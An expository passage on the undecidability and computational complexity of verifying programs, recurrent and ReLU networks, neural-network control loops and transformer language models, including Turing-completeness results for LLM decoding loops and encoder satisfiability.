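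A checker can search a small controller exhaustively. Suppose a motor controller has 20 bits of memory and reads 8 bits from its sensors at each step. It has about a million states with 256 possible inputs in each, so there are about 268 million transitions. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every input, and repeats this from each new state it finds. Even at a million transitions per second, it finishes in under five minutes. If it never finds a state in which the motor runs with the safety door open, no sequence of inputs, however long, can lead to one. For this controller, the checker is sound and complete and always finishes.

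Tools that do this are called model checkers. In 2016, Pressler called model checking by far the most widely used kind of formal verification in industry, and explained that the programs with the strictest requirements had mostly been small. But ten such controllers working together have 200 bits of memory and up to 1.6 × 10^60 combined states. Checking each controller separately doesn't in general avoid this problem, because a fault may depend on how the controllers interact.

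A system with a short description can also be hard to check. Pressler gives an example of seven one-line functions that use only true-or-false values and have no loops or recursion. Programs of this kind can encode any formula of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c...", so computing their results is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

### Hard cases and ordinary programs

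These hardness results describe the worst case. Programmers usually have a reason to expect their loops to end, such as a counter that falls on every round, and a tool can often find that reason. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested language models on 2,328 C programs from an international verification competition. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input. A correct "stops" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so the researchers counted an answer only if ten attempts by the same model agreed. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 3,520 and 3,448, behind only PROTON, the specialised tool that had won the competition.

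For each program that doesn't always stop, the competition also requires a description of an endless run that a separate program can check. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41% of the programs it correctly put in this group. For the rest, it offered no usable proof, so a user who needs certainty would still have to find one. The models also did worse on longer programs. Since the programs and their answers are public, the models may have seen some of them in training.

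Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that an algorithm can quickly decide halting for a share of Turing machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. This has little to do with the programs that people write, because the algorithm works by recognising a kind of crash that is typical of random machines. The machines' tape has a left edge, where the head starts. A random machine with many states rarely returns to the same state soon, so its head moves left and right as if by coin flips, and almost always falls off the edge before any state repeats.

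Such percentages also depend on how programs are numbered. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership for all numbers except a set whose share of the numbers up to n shrinks to zero as n grows. If the i-th program had the number 2^i and every other number stood for a program that halts immediately, the halting problem would be almost decidable, although no program would be easier to analyse. If the numbering must instead give every computable function a share of the numbers that does not shrink to zero, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a positive fraction of programs, however large the programs get.

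Calude and Stay (2007), in *Most programs stop quickly or never halt*, considered running time instead. They prove that, for random programs of a given length, one can calculate a waiting time after which a program that is still running has less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping. They assume a computable probability distribution for running times in advance, so the estimate is only as good as that assumption. The estimate is also for random programs, and an attacker doesn't choose programs at random.

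Pressler recommends studying the programs that people actually write and the faults that actually occur. Pressler cites a study of catastrophic failures in large distributed systems, in which Ding Yuan and colleagues attributed 92% of the failures to mishandling errors that the software had explicitly reported. They also found that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the failures. Theorems about the worst case give no reason to expect such simple causes.

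Worst-case hardness is a better guide when an opponent chooses the input, or when the program's own task is hard. Suppose a short program deletes its files if the cryptographic hash of its input, a fixed-length fingerprint, equals a certain value. The program always stops, but finding an input that triggers the deletion means reversing the hash, which cryptographers design to be infeasible. Login software has the same form, since it lets a user in if the hash of the password matches a stored value.

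## Recurrent and repeated neural networks

A neural network with a fixed number of units can store the whole tape of a Turing machine in the value of a single unit, provided that value can have any number of digits. The main undecidability results about neural networks rely on values of unlimited size or precision.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A network's width is the number of neurons in its widest hidden layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Training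 adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on examples, but a person can also set them by hand.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, whatever its weights. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that.

A network applied once performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. A recurrent network feeds some of its output back as input to the next step, using the same weights every time. In the simplest case, we apply a network N to a starting point x to get N(x), then again to get N(N(x)), and so on. This feedback provides the unlimited updates that a universal computer needs, and ReLU lets each update depend on the stored data, but the network still needs a memory that can grow.

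### A tape in a single number

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) explain in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that a design with 886 neurons can simulate any Turing machine, with one machine step per update.

With the obvious encoding of a tape of bits as a binary fraction, where 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.101, a ReLU network can't always read the first bit correctly. The network computes a continuous function, but the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and fractions on either side of one half can be arbitrarily close. The encoding is also ambiguous, because the binary fractions 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number but stand for different tapes.

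Siegelmann and Sontag avoided both problems by writing the tape as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become the digits 3, 1, 3, which stand for 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. A number that starts with the digit 1 is between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is between 3/4 and 1. No tape has a code between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function can give the first digit by rising from 1 to 3 across this gap. One such function is 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4), which equals 1 up to x = 1/2 and 3 from x = 3/4 onwards.

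Once the network has the first digit, it can remove it by multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting the digit:

| Stored number | First digit | Bit | Four times the number, minus the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/64 | 3 | 1 | 7/16 |
| 7/16 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The network puts a bit back at the front by adding the bit's digit to the number and dividing the sum by 4. Adding 3 to 7/16 and dividing by 4 gives 55/64 again.

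The number therefore works like the stack of a pushdown automaton, where only the top item is accessible. Two such numbers make a full tape, one for each side of the head. When the head moves right, the network takes a digit off the right-hand number and puts the digit it has just written onto the left-hand one. Cocke and Minsky split the tape in the same way for tag systems, but their encoding needs about a million symbols to store twenty cells, while this one needs only twenty digits.

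### A network four neurons wide

Engineers who verify a network usually ask about a whole region of inputs. To test whether an image classifier is robust, they may ask whether changing each pixel of a photograph by at most a small amount can make the classifier mislabel it. The possible altered images form a box with one dimension for each pixel value. A box is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Verification tools commonly take convex regions as input.

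The base-4 encoding is badly suited to such regions. The valid encodings lie between 0 and 1, but they have a total length of zero, and there are invalid numbers between any two of them. Suppose a network simulates a Turing machine, and we ask whether any point in a box leads to the state that represents halting. An invalid point might lead there even if the machine never halts. The answer would then be "yes" when it should be "no", and the reduction would fail.

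A preliminary network that corrected invalid inputs would not help. A continuous function maps connected regions to connected regions, and the set of valid encodings contains no connected piece larger than a point. A network that mapped every point in the box to a valid encoding would therefore map them all to the same one.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, found a way round this in November 2026 by making the network detect invalid inputs as it runs. They proved that for every Turing machine there is a ReLU network of width 4 which, applied again and again, simulates the machine exactly on every valid encoding. It also permanently flags any other input as soon as an invalid digit comes to the front. The network passes four numbers between 0 and 1 from each repetition to the next:

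- the tape to the left of the head
- the machine's state, followed by the rest of the tape
- scratch space for intermediate results
- a flag, which starts at 0

At the start of each repetition, the network checks the machine's state and the first digit of each half of the tape. For a tape number x, it computes an error that is 0 if 4x is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive otherwise. If the error is larger than the flag, the network raises the flag to match. The flag never falls. After these checks, the network simulates part of the machine's run. A point counts as reaching the target only if the flag is still 0.

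The number 1/3 is 0.111... in base 4, so it encodes a tape of 0s. Four times 1/3 is 4/3, which is between 1 and 2, so the error is 0, and every later digit passes in the same way. The number 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which doesn't encode a tape. Four times 1/8 is 1/2, which gives an error of 1/2, so the flag rises to 1/2 in the first repetition. This starting point can never reach the target, whatever happens to the other three numbers. The network doesn't check digits that never come to the front, but those digits can't affect the simulation.

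In *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm had earlier built a network of width 12 that works on a whole region, but only approximately. Approximation isn't good enough for a long simulation, because each shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4.

If the simulated machine is universal, a single fixed network can run any program, and the starting point determines which one. No algorithm can then decide, for every starting point, whether this network will ever reach its target.

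### How a time limit changes the difficulty

Suppose we have a network, a starting region, a target region and perhaps a limit on the number of repetitions. The reachability question is whether any point in the starting region reaches the target within the limit. Bournez and colleagues proved that its difficulty depends on the limit, even for networks of width 4:

| Limit on repetitions | Difficulty |
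|---|---|
| written as a row of marks | NP-complete |
| written in digits | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. NEXP-complete has the corresponding meaning for NEXP.

If the limit is written in unary, as a row of marks, every "yes" has a short certificate. Each time a ReLU is applied during a run, it either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we know which it does each time, the final state is a linear function of the starting point, and the conditions on the starting point become linear inequalities. If these inequalities have a solution, they have one whose fractions are reasonably short. That solution is the certificate, and a checker can confirm it by running the network.

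A limit written in digits can allow exponentially many repetitions, as in bounded halting. Here the starting point is also unknown and may encode an exponentially long input, which is why the problem is NEXP-complete. Without a limit, the problem is still semi-decidable, because a search can try one repetition, then two, and so on.

The flag matters for the bounded problems, where the question covers a region of unknown inputs. It isn't needed for the bottom row of the table, because the proof of undecidability starts from a single valid encoding, so there are no invalid inputs to exclude.

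Verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 3, while its complexity at width 2 is still an open question. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification grows with the number of layers or repetitions, even when the width is limited. They note that depth is also the main factor in the running time of exact verification tools, but add that worst-case analysis alone can't explain how those tools perform on trained networks.

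Even estimating the lowest value that an output can take, to within any fixed error smaller than 1/4, is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, depending on the limit in the same way.

### Rice's theorem and recurrent language models

Many requirements, such as robustness to small changes in the input, are behavioural properties. Rice's theorem would make all of them undecidable if recurrent networks could replace programs in its proof. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a version of the theorem for what they call RNN machines. These machines have an infinite row of registers. They have instructions for vector addition, matrix multiplication and ReLU, as well as for adding 1, subtracting 1, jumping to another instruction and halting.

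The counting and jumping instructions are already Turing-complete without the neural ones, so the result is about programs that can include neural networks. It doesn't directly apply to a network with fixed weights in a plain loop. Dantsin and Wolpert note that the result doesn't rule out algorithms that test restricted classes of networks.

Their example of an undecidable property is robustness, which they define as continuity. A ReLU network that runs for a fixed number of steps trivially has this property, because the function it computes is always continuous. Engineers usually want the stronger guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the answer.

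Questions about more ordinary recurrent networks need their own reductions, and Chen and colleagues found several for language models. A recurrent language model updates its state with each token it reads, and its possible next tokens include a marker that ends the text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens and the end marker gives the probability of the whole text. For ReLU models with rational weights, Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide any of the following in general:

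- whether the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1
- whether any text has a probability above a given threshold
- whether two models give every text the same probability
- whether a model with at most a given number of neurons could do the same job

A model is consistent if the probabilities it gives to all finite texts add up to 1. If the total is smaller, the model has some chance of writing forever. To prove that consistency is undecidable, Chen and colleagues built a model whose only token, apart from the end marker, is the letter a. Its hidden state simulates a Turing machine as the text gets longer. Until the machine halts, the probability of the end marker falls quickly, from about 12% at the first step to 2% at the second. If the machine never halts, all finite texts together get less than 15% of the probability. If it halts, a neuron switches on and the end marker slowly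 becomes more likely, until it is almost certain. The model is therefore consistent if and only if the machine halts.

The result about thresholds follows from the same model. If the machine never halts, no text has a probability above 12%, but if it halts, some long text has a probability of at least 25%.

To show that no algorithm can decide whether two models are equivalent, Chen and colleagues used a model that gives the letter and the end marker equal probability at every step, except that they get about 27% and 73% at the step where the machine halts. This model is equivalent to one that always gives equal probabilities if and only if the machine never halts, so deciding equivalence would solve the halting problem. Since the always-equal model needs no hidden neurons, deciding how far the first model can be simplified would solve it too.

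*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) considers the threshold question for texts in a given regular language, such as all texts that contain a certain phrase. The question is undecidable, but the proof uses the language of all texts, so it doesn't show whether any particular phrase makes the question hard.

If a model is known to be consistent, the threshold question is decidable. We can list texts and add up their probabilities until either one text exceeds the threshold or too little probability remains for any other text to exceed it. But no computable function of the model's size limits the length of the most probable text, because such a limit would also bound the running times in the Busy Beaver problem. For texts whose length is polynomial in the model's size, the problem is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues regard this as some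 justification for translation systems that search for a good output without guaranteeing it is the most probable.

### Networks that control physical systems

A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the speed of a car and its distance from the next one, and issues a command. The physical system, which engineers call the plant, then moves to a new state. The controller's output therefore affects its next input, so if the controller is a neural network, the whole loop acts like a recurrent network even when the controller has no internal feedback.

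Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every loop of a neural-network controller and a plant, whether the loop ever reaches an unsafe state. Researchers already knew that the problem was undecidable for complicated plants, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that it remains undecidable with the simplest possible plant, which just adopts the controller's output as its new state.

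The construction simulates a two-counter machine instead of storing a tape in the digits of a fraction. Each counter can hold any whole number, and the machine's program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. The halting problem for these machines is undecidable. At each step, the network takes the current line number and the two counter values as input and outputs the next three values.

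The network contains a small group of neurons for each line of the program. All the groups run at once, but only the one for the current line changes anything. A ReLU network can test whether the current line p is line k by computing ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1), which is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number p.

The problem remains undecidable for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, even if we know the exact starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one by widening the network and spreading each step over seven repetitions. But the plant has to preserve two counters of any size without error, which the speed and position of a real car can't do.

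For a large class of plants, it is at least semi-decidable whether an unsafe state is reachable from a given starting region. This class includes plants that switch between several linear rules, as some models of adaptive cruise control do. For some systems, engineers do not need to follow the loop step by step. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) look for a condition that every step preserves, which turns a question about a recurrent network into questions about networks without feedback.

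### A single pass through a network

For a ReLU network without feedback, it is decidable whether any input in a convex region can produce an output in a forbidden region. A checker can go through every combination of ReLUs that pass their input on and ReLUs that output 0. Each combination reduces the question to a list of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve quickly. However, a network with 300 hidden neurons has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations.

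Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, although according to Schilling and Zimmermann, Sälzer and Lange later had to repair parts of the proof. Bournez and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete for networks of width 4. In practice, there are often fewer combinations, because many neurons may behave the same way for every input in the region. The running time of exact verification tools depends largely on how many neurons vary in behaviour across the region.

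Some networks use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, or tanh, a similar curve from −1 to 1. Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for these networks in general. The question is connected to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski. He showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "for every", and asked whether this would still be true if the statements also included the exponential function.

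*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is decidable for a certain class of networks if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction is simple. If y is the sigmoid of x, then (e^x + 1)y = e^x, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem can handle any condition on a sigmoid network.

In the other direction, a verification question has to express the product of two unknown numbers, while a network of this kind only multiplies by fixed weights. Isac and colleagues use logarithms, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. For any x between 0 and 1, they obtain the logarithm from the inverses of the two smooth functions:

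sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

A verification question can ask for an input that produces a given output, so it can use an inverse. But the proof relies on the term ln(1 + x), which comes from a third, much less common activation function, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). A positive answer to Tarski's question would provide a verification method for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but a negative answer might not rule one out.

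Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations beyond those that follow from the basic rules of exponentiation. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, gave a new proof of the 1996 result that also assumes the conjecture. The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, derived another result from it. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable under mild assumptions, without assuming the conjecture.

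An engineer can often avoid Tarski's problem by letting the checker give either answer when an output is very close to the forbidden region. Verification then becomes NP-complete for common smooth activation functions. Bournez and colleagues prove that this holds even at width 6.

Real computers round numbers, which leaves only finitely many inputs but can still make verification harder in theory. Isac and colleagues report that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks, which store numbers in few bits, if the requirements can refer to individual bits. Rounding breaks the linearity that makes a network easy to analyse for each fixed choice of active ReLUs.

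### Precision, training and expansion

Ordinary hardware can't run the tape simulations for long. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand, the part that stores its digits. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so the number can hold about 12 tape cells. Double precision, with a 53-bit significand, raises this to about 26.

Because errors grow fourfold with each shift, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after five shifts and is then larger than the entire range of the stored number. The network can't correct this by rounding to the nearest valid encoding, because two tapes that agree in their first m cells have encodings at most 4^−m apart. However small the error is, some different tapes have encodings that are closer together than the size of the error.

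The counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's construction have a different limit. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. Beyond that, adding 1 may leave the number unchanged. A counter that encodes a whole tape would reach this limit after at most about two dozen cells.

These limits make questions about a network on fixed hardware decidable, but a recurrent network with 1,000 stored 32-bit values still has about 10^9,633 possible states. If software instead stored exact fractions and used more memory as they grew, the undecidability results would apply to it under the usual idealisation of unlimited memory.

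The NEXP-completeness result also relies on unrealistic precision, because its starting points can have exponentially many digits. NP-completeness depends less on precision, because if the network may be wide, a proof can give each true-or-false variable its own input and doesn't have to store a long string in one number.

The networks in these proofs also differ from those that people use, because researchers chose their weights to imitate a machine. The theorems rule out a verifier that works for every network, but they don't show that training ever produces a network like these. In their one result about training, Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer recurrent language model that has a chance of writing forever. Training it on a one-letter text would leave it unchanged, because no small adjustment improves it. But they chose its weights themselves, and the example shows only that training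 doesn't guarantee consistency, not that the consistency of trained models is hard to determine.

The simulation also has to expand small differences, since it multiplies by 4 whenever it brings a new digit to the front. Some networks can't do this because their designers restrict the weights so that no step can move two states further apart. Some deep equilibrium models, which apply one block of layers repeatedly until the result settles, are restricted in this way. If two starting points differ by a millionth, their states will never differ by more than that, so a digit far down the number can never have a large effect.

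Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability within a time limit is therefore easier for non-expanding networks, and no longer NEXP-complete or undecidable. A simple argument supports this if a small margin of error is acceptable. Each test run also approximates the runs from all nearby starting points, so a fine enough grid of test runs covers the whole starting region for as many steps as the tests last. The claim is still a conjecture for exact questions. Ordinary training also doesn't prevent a network from expanding small differences.

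## Language models and transformers

A recurrent network needs numbers of unlimited precision to store a tape, but a language model can store one in the text it writes. The loop that runs the model again after each token updates this memory. This can work even if nobody designed the model's weights for the purpose, as long as the model responds correctly to a fixed list of short inputs.

Ordinary text generation isn't Turing-complete, because tokens that drop out of the context window are lost, so the system has only finitely many states. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) therefore changed which part of the text the model reads.

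In their version, the window starts at the beginning of a string that may be much longer than the window. The model reads the tokens in the window, then the software adds the response to the end of the string and moves the window along by one token. Whatever the model writes eventually enters the window. But if the model adds exactly one token each time, the unread part of the string never gets longer. Schuurmans and colleagues let the model add more than one token at a time by having it write until it produces a special stop marker, which the software discards. They call this extended decoding.

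| Loop | The model reads | Tokens added per step | Equivalent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | the latest tokens | one | finite-state machine |
| generalised | the next unread tokens | one | linear bounded automaton |
| extended | the next unread tokens | one or more | Turing machine |

Schuurmans and colleagues concede that such a loop may seem peculiar. Developers train a language model to predict the token right after the window, but this loop puts the prediction somewhere else.

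### Lag systems

Hao Wang introduced Lag systems in 1963 as a variation on tag systems, which read one symbol and delete several at each step. A Lag system has a number N and a list of rules, each of which assigns a string to a sequence of N symbols. At each step, the system reads the first N symbols of its current string, appends the string that the matching rule assigns, and deletes only the first symbol.

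Every deterministic decoding loop is a Lag system. We can feed the model each possible full window in turn and write down its response as a rule. The list of rules is finite, though in the earlier example it would have 10^5,000,000 entries, one for each window. Deleting the first symbol corresponds to moving the window along by one token. This translation proves that the loop can't do more than a Lag system can. To prove that the loop is Turing-complete, one has to find a model that follows the rules of a universal Lag system.

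Such a system needs a way to move a head left and right, although it only ever reads the front of its string and writes at the end. Schuurmans and colleagues treat the string as a ring. If the system appends each symbol just as it read it, the string rotates, and after a full turn every symbol is back in its place. A mark on one symbol represents the head. With rules that read two symbols, the mark can move one place to the left:

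| String | Symbols read | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|
| a b c* d | a b | a |
| b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| d a b* c | | |

The mark was on c and is now on b. Moving it to the right is much harder. A rule depends on a symbol and its right-hand neighbour but can rewrite only the symbol, so information travels only to the left. To reach the right-hand neighbour, it has to go almost all the way round the ring. Schuurmans and colleagues use two signals that circle at different speeds. Moving the mark one place to the right in a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, which is 980,201 steps for 100 symbols.

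When the head reaches the end of the used tape, a rule appends two symbols, a blank square and a new end marker. Only rules of this kind make the string longer. Without them the system is a linear bounded automaton, so whether it halts is decidable.

### Testing a model on every rule

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They then developed a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly when the software always picked the most likely token. Schuurmans had obtained a similar result in 2023 for a language model with an external memory, but in that case ordinary software did some of the computing by parsing the model's output.

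That version of Gemini is no longer in service, so nobody outside Google can repeat the check. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore uses a Llama 4 model, whose weights Meta has published. Its Lag system is slightly smaller, with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and only 14 of the rules append two symbols. Each symbol is a triple of a tape symbol, a machine state and a position mark, written as a pair of tokens. The prompt contains the entire list of rules. An automated search found the wording by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, the model got all 1,857 rules right.

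These tests prove something about runs of unlimited length, which tests don't normally do. At every step the model receives only the prompt and two symbols, and it always gives the same response to the same pair. Of the 62,001 possible pairs, only the 1,857 that have rules can occur in a correct run. If the model responds correctly to each of these, every step is correct, and the loop simulates the Lag system on any correctly coded string for as long as it runs.

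In this computation, the model only finds a pair in a list and copies out the answer. A database with 1,857 rows could replace it and the loop would still be Turing-complete, because the unlimited computing power comes from the loop and the string. The experiment shows that a language model can follow a long rule table without a mistake.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a language model fails at planning or arithmetic, the cause can't be an inherent computational limit, because some prompt exists for every computable behaviour. For ordinary use, this follows only in a very weak sense. The theorem is about extended decoding, so the prompt may be a program written out in token pairs, and running it may take nearly a million calls to the model for one move of the Turing machine's head. They acknowledge that computational complexity limits which behaviours people can obtain in practice.

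### Untrained networks with a learned code

Lewandowski and colleagues also tried three kinds of untrained network with random weights: an attention network of the kind used in language models, a recurrent network, and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. These networks can't follow written instructions, so there was no prompt. Instead, a separate encoder network turned each of the 249 symbols into a row of numbers, and a decoder network turned the random network's output back into a symbol.

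The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on all 1,857 rules and left the random network between them unchanged. With codes of 64 numbers, they found a code that reproduced every rule for all 30 random starting points of each design. This took at most 20,000 rounds of training, and sometimes only about 1,000.

The proof requires only that different symbols have different codes, but training chose the codes to make the answers come out right. The codes for 249 symbols and a stop marker contain 250 × 64 = 16,000 adjustable numbers. The rule table has 1,857 rules, and each needs about eight bits to pick one symbol out of 249, so the table takes about 15,000 bits. The codes are therefore large enough to hold the whole table.

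The code can't do all the computation. It translates each symbol separately, but the right answer depends on two symbols together, so the random network has to combine them. The code also can't carry out a long computation in advance, because it is the same for every program and every input. The loop with its code is therefore a genuine universal computer. The random network mixes two rows of numbers in a way that is complicated enough for researchers to find codes that work with it, so in effect they programmed the code rather than the network.

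Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, since people can then use words, but doesn't create its computing power. This conclusion is reasonable if the computing power comes from the decoding loop. It doesn't mean that an untrained network already has the abilities of a trained one.

### Greedy decoding and the unlimited string

Both experiments used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, and fixed every other source of randomness. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and a single mistake ruins a long simulation. If the model applied each rule correctly with a probability of 99.99%, its chance of completing a single move to the right on a tape of 100 symbols would be less than 1 in 10^42. Even with one mistake per million steps, the chance would be only about 38%.

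The string must have no limit on its length. Ordinary software outside the model stores it, moves the window and removes the stop markers. If the string has to fit on a given disk, the system's behaviour is decidable, as it is for any finite machine.

### What is undecidable about one fixed model

If we fix the Llama model, its prompt, the code and the loop, and vary only the starting string, the halting problem translates into a question about this one system.

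1. Take any Turing machine M and any input w.
2. Write both on a tape for the universal machine with 15 states.
3. Translate this tape into a string for the Lag system, and the string into token pairs.
4. Start the loop on these tokens, with the instruction to stop when the model writes a symbol that combines a halting state with the symbol being scanned. The loop stops if and only if M halts on w.
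5. An algorithm that could tell, for every starting string, whether the loop stops would therefore decide the halting problem.

So no algorithm can predict which strings will make this particular model run forever when it runs in this way. This is true even though anyone can download the weights and the researchers know the model's response to every pair of symbols that matters.

The theorem covers the problem of deciding, for each given string, whether it makes the loop run forever. Whether any such string exists is a single question outside the theorem, and the answer is yes, because some strings encode machines that never halt.

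A different question is whether any string can make the loop write "sorry". If the string is correctly coded, the model writes only the token pairs in the code, so it can't write "sorry" unless one of those pairs spells it. Nobody has checked what the model does with strings that don't follow the code, but the theorem doesn't rule out determining whether any of them leads to "sorry".

If a different code used "sorry" for the symbol that ends the simulation, and the model still followed every rule correctly, no algorithm could tell for every string whether the model would eventually write "sorry". That result concerns a separate question for each string, whereas a developer who wants to rule out one fault in one model over all inputs has a single question.

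### How attention works

Llama and Gemini are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer turns each token into a row of numbers and may add information about the token's position. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of values computed from those positions. A small feedforward network, often a ReLU network, then processes the result.

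Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes three ways of converting scores into weights. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, they give:

| Kind of attention | Weights |
|---|---|
| softmax | 0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484 |
| average-hard | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| unique-hard, leftmost | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Real language models use softmax, which makes each attention weight proportional to e^score. Theorists often prefer hard attention because it can pick out one position exactly. Softmax gives every position some weight, so in a very long text thousands of low-scoring positions can together outweigh a high-scoring one.

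It was long unclear whether softmax transformers are Turing-complete when they can write a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) of any length and look back at all of it. Earlier proofs used hard attention to find the square under a Turing machine's head. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by simulating a counter machine instead. Each token in the chain of thought records one step of the machine, so a counter's value is the number of steps that raised it minus the number that lowered it. Softmax attention is good at comparing these numbers because it can average over the whole text to get the proportion of each kind of token.

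Without information about positions, this method works for inputs such as a row of a's, but it can't even recognise palindromes. It works for all inputs when given the distance between tokens. Jiang and colleagues also multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so that high scores keep their influence as the text grows.

Unlike the Llama result, their theorem concerns idealised transformers whose window grows with the text, and it shows that a suitable transformer exists for each task without examining any existing model. It also guarantees that an idealised training procedure that sees all inputs up to some sufficient length will find a transformer that is correct at every length. Real training differs from this procedure, but Jiang and colleagues report that transformers trained on tasks such as recognising prime numbers also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

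### Transformers that read their input once

A spam filter can use an encoder, a transformer that reads the whole message once, without looping, and accepts or rejects it. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), softmax encoders can't compute more than fixed-depth circuits can, and probably can't evaluate nested Boolean formulas. An encoder always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

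Undecidability arises again when a question covers all possible messages. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied satisfiability, the problem of determining whether a given encoder accepts any input. Many verification questions have this form. For example, to check that a filter accepts only messages in which every keyword is followed by a permitted value, one can ask whether it accepts any message in which a keyword is not.

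Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for all idealised encoders that use average-hard attention and receive each token's position i together with the sum of all positions up to i. The proof is a reduction from a relative of Wang's tiling problem, in which square tiles must have matching edges. The input lists tiles meant to fill a growing triangle. The encoder uses attention to find each tile's neighbours and compare their edges, and it accepts only a complete and correct arrangement.

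The encoder only has to check an arrangement, not find one, and a weak machine can do that. Anyone who wants to know whether an acceptable input exists has to search for it. Trying longer and longer inputs will eventually find an acceptable one if it exists, so the problem is semi-decidable.

The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits used in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It becomes decidable if the input's length is limited, and is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.

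Fixing the number of bits also makes the problem decidable for inputs of any length. With b bits there are only 2^b different numbers, so the information about positions must eventually repeat, and attention can make only a limited number of distinctions in a long text. This case is the closest to real hardware, but deciding the problem can take a great deal of computation. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that it is NEXP-hard if the designer may choose the information about positions freely.

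### Softmax attention and polynomial equations

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that undecidability requires neither hard attention nor elaborate information about positions. In the 2026 version of the paper, they show that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax encoders with two attention layers and no information about positions. Such an encoder has no access to the order of the tokens, so its output depends only on how often each one occurs.

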